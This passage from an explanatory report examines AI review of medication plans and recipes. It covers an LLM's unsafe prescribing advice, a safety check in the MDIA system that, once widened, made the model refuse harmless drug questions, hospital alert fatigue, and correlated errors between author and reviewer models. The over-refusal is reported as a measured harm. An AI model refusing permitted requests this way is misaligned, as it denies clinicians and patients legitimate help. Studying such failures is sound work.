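| Choosing an unsafe way to reach the right goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

Only the 25 false statements (14%) were errors of fact, and a drug database could have prevented some of them. For example, the model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, in three different ways across three records. A database wouldn't have helped with most of the other failures.

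One patient, a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), was taking verapamil. The model correctly flagged the drug, which is contraindicated in heart failure, and recommended stopping it immediately. But verapamil also slows the heart in atrial fibrillation, which was probably why she was taking it, and the clinician wanted a safer alternative and a specialist's opinion first. This was the only failure the clinician rated as potentially severe. The prompt may be partly responsible, because one of its examples of a good answer begins "Stop verapamil immediately". The prompt also barred the model from recommending a specialist referral unless it said what should happen.

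In another case, a 56-year-old woman was taking two ramipril tablets, one of 2.5 mg and one of 1.25 mg, to make up her intended dose of 3.75 mg. The model called this a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, although the prompt included a warning about exactly this situation. So a reviewing model can also overlook an instruction that is still in its context.

The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. The average review score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on fifteen or more, but patients on more medicines were also older and had more illnesses. Stronger models than gpt-oss-120b would probably do better, but the researchers couldn't run the largest ones inside the secure system that held the records.

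### A safety check applied too widely

Each of the 12 healthy reviews that the model wrongly flagged would have taken a clinician some time. False alarms can also make a system less useful when no person reviews them. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a seven-component system, built on Google's Gemini models, that answers clinicians' questions. Its prompts include a safety check that compares the drugs in a request with the patient's condition. The check includes a short list of dangerous combinations, such as isotretinoin (an acne drug) in pregnancy and loperamide (a diarrhoea drug) with a fever. If the system finds one, it refuses the request or adds a warning to the text.

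At first the check applied only to writing tasks, such as translating a patient's leaflet. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco extended it to every type of task, the overall score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50 cases. The model had begun to refuse harmless requests that mentioned drugs, including educational questions and requests for help countering medical misinformation. Similarly, blocking the word "peanut" in a recipe also removes useful warnings.

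They then limited the check to text that tells someone what to take, such as a prescription or discharge instructions. The narrower check raised the score by 2.2 points on the full set of 525 cases. Neither the earlier drop nor this gain is precise. A score on 50 cases has a standard error of about 7 points, and another change that seemed to gain 3.4 points on 50 cases lost 2.5 on all 525. The 2.2-point gain is no larger than the standard error of a score on the full set. The refusals themselves are better evidence that the wider check did harm than the size of the drop is.

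### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have long dealt with false alarms from prescribing software, which interrupts doctors when an order conflicts with a recorded allergy or another drug. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts. An earlier review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%.

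Allergy alerts can perform even worse. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 allergy alerts that one Alabama hospital's software showed in 2023 to prescribers, who overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the drug after the hospital recorded the allergy, presumably without serious trouble.

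An override doesn't prove that an alert was false. Prescribers most often said they would take precautions, which may sometimes have been true. But physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss them. Prescribers also overrode 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, almost the same share as for milder reactions. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides were inappropriate, depending on the study, so some of the ignored alerts were real warnings.

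### Why most alarms can be false

An accurate checker can still raise mostly false alarms if the problem it looks for is rare. From the randomly chosen patients, Normand and colleagues estimated that their model would flag everyone with a problem in the general population and wrongly flag 7.7% of everyone else. The table applies these two rates to 100,000 patients:

| Patients with the problem | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
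|---|---|---|---|
| 41,500 | 41,500 | 4,505 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7,623 | 88% |
| 140 | 140 | 7,689 | 98% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row. The first row uses the researchers' estimate of how many patients have any prescribing problem that needs action, which is why false alarms were a small share of the alarms in their study. The last row uses the share of patients who are breaking one of eight safety indicators at any moment. (The researchers dropped the other two indicators because of programming errors.) A checker that looked for only those eight problems would probably raise fewer false alarms, but even if it wrongly flagged only 1% of patients, it would raise 999 false alarms for 140 true ones.

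False alarms accumulate over a long plan too. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of safe dishes, independently of one another, 30% of completely safe weekly menus will get at least one false alarm. If the menus also meet the target of one violation in 35,000 dishes, 100,000 weekly menus will contain 100 unsafe dishes, and the checker will raise about 35,000 false alarms. This hardly matters if a program replaces each flagged dish automatically, but a person who has to read every alarm will probably start dismissing them, as the doctors in Alabama did.

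Giving the checker more information can reduce false alarms considerably. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 193 correct runs of an agent working with patient records and made 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as a dose ten times too high. Six open models then judged the originals and the copies. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had received, they flagged only 6% to 8% of the correct runs and detected most of the errors. A reviewer who sees only the names of the dishes on a menu is in a similar position to the judges who saw only the answer.

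Another option is to have a second checker review each alarm before anyone acts on it. The second checker can also look for violations the first one missed. Both uses help much less if the two checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Reviewers that share the author's mistakes

The same problem arises between the model that writes a plan and the model that reviews it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine sets of problems in maths, logic and general or specialist knowledge. One model answered a question and another judged whether the answer was right. They measured the benefit of this review as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the share of all answers that were correct. If 70% of all answers and 80% of accepted answers are correct, the benefit is 10 percentage points.

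The benefit was smallest when a model reviewed its own answers, larger when it reviewed answers from other models in its family, and largest when it reviewed answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. More generally, reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were reviewing.

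Reviews also helped more in maths and logic than in tests of factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Whether mafé contains peanut is a factual question, so a second model may add little if the first one didn't know. It could still help if the first model knew but failed to apply the rule. (CARE's critic is a slightly different case, because it reviews recipes written by people.)

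Other studies also find that related models make similar mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. Choosing a model from a different developer may therefore help less as models improve.

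Using a model from a different developer doesn't always help now. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared the errors of a large Qwen model with those of a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model, which comes from a different developer. On a scale where 1 means that two models err on exactly the same claims, the large Qwen model scored 0.78 with the Gemma model and only 0.52 with the smaller Qwen model. When the large Qwen model and the Gemma model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of 124 claims.

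Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested how many more errors a second review finds, using 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

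The mixed pair's errors also overlapped. Claude's review found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. If the two had been independent, together they would have found about 96, but they found 85. (A program decided which errors each review had found by comparing locations and keywords, so the counts are approximate.)

None of these five studies tested allergens or prescriptions. The evidence favours using a reviewer from another model family, but it doesn't support assuming that the reviewer's errors will be independent of the author's. If the author and reviewer each miss 1% of peanut dishes, the pair could miss anywhere from one in 10,000 (if their errors are independent) to one in 100 (if they overlook the same dishes).

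A checker that isn't a language model is less likely to share those errors. In Ghafouri's test, the judges and a rule-based program with access to the full patient record together caught 97% of the planted errors. But the program had also helped select the 193 correct runs, so it could not have raised a false alarm on any of them.
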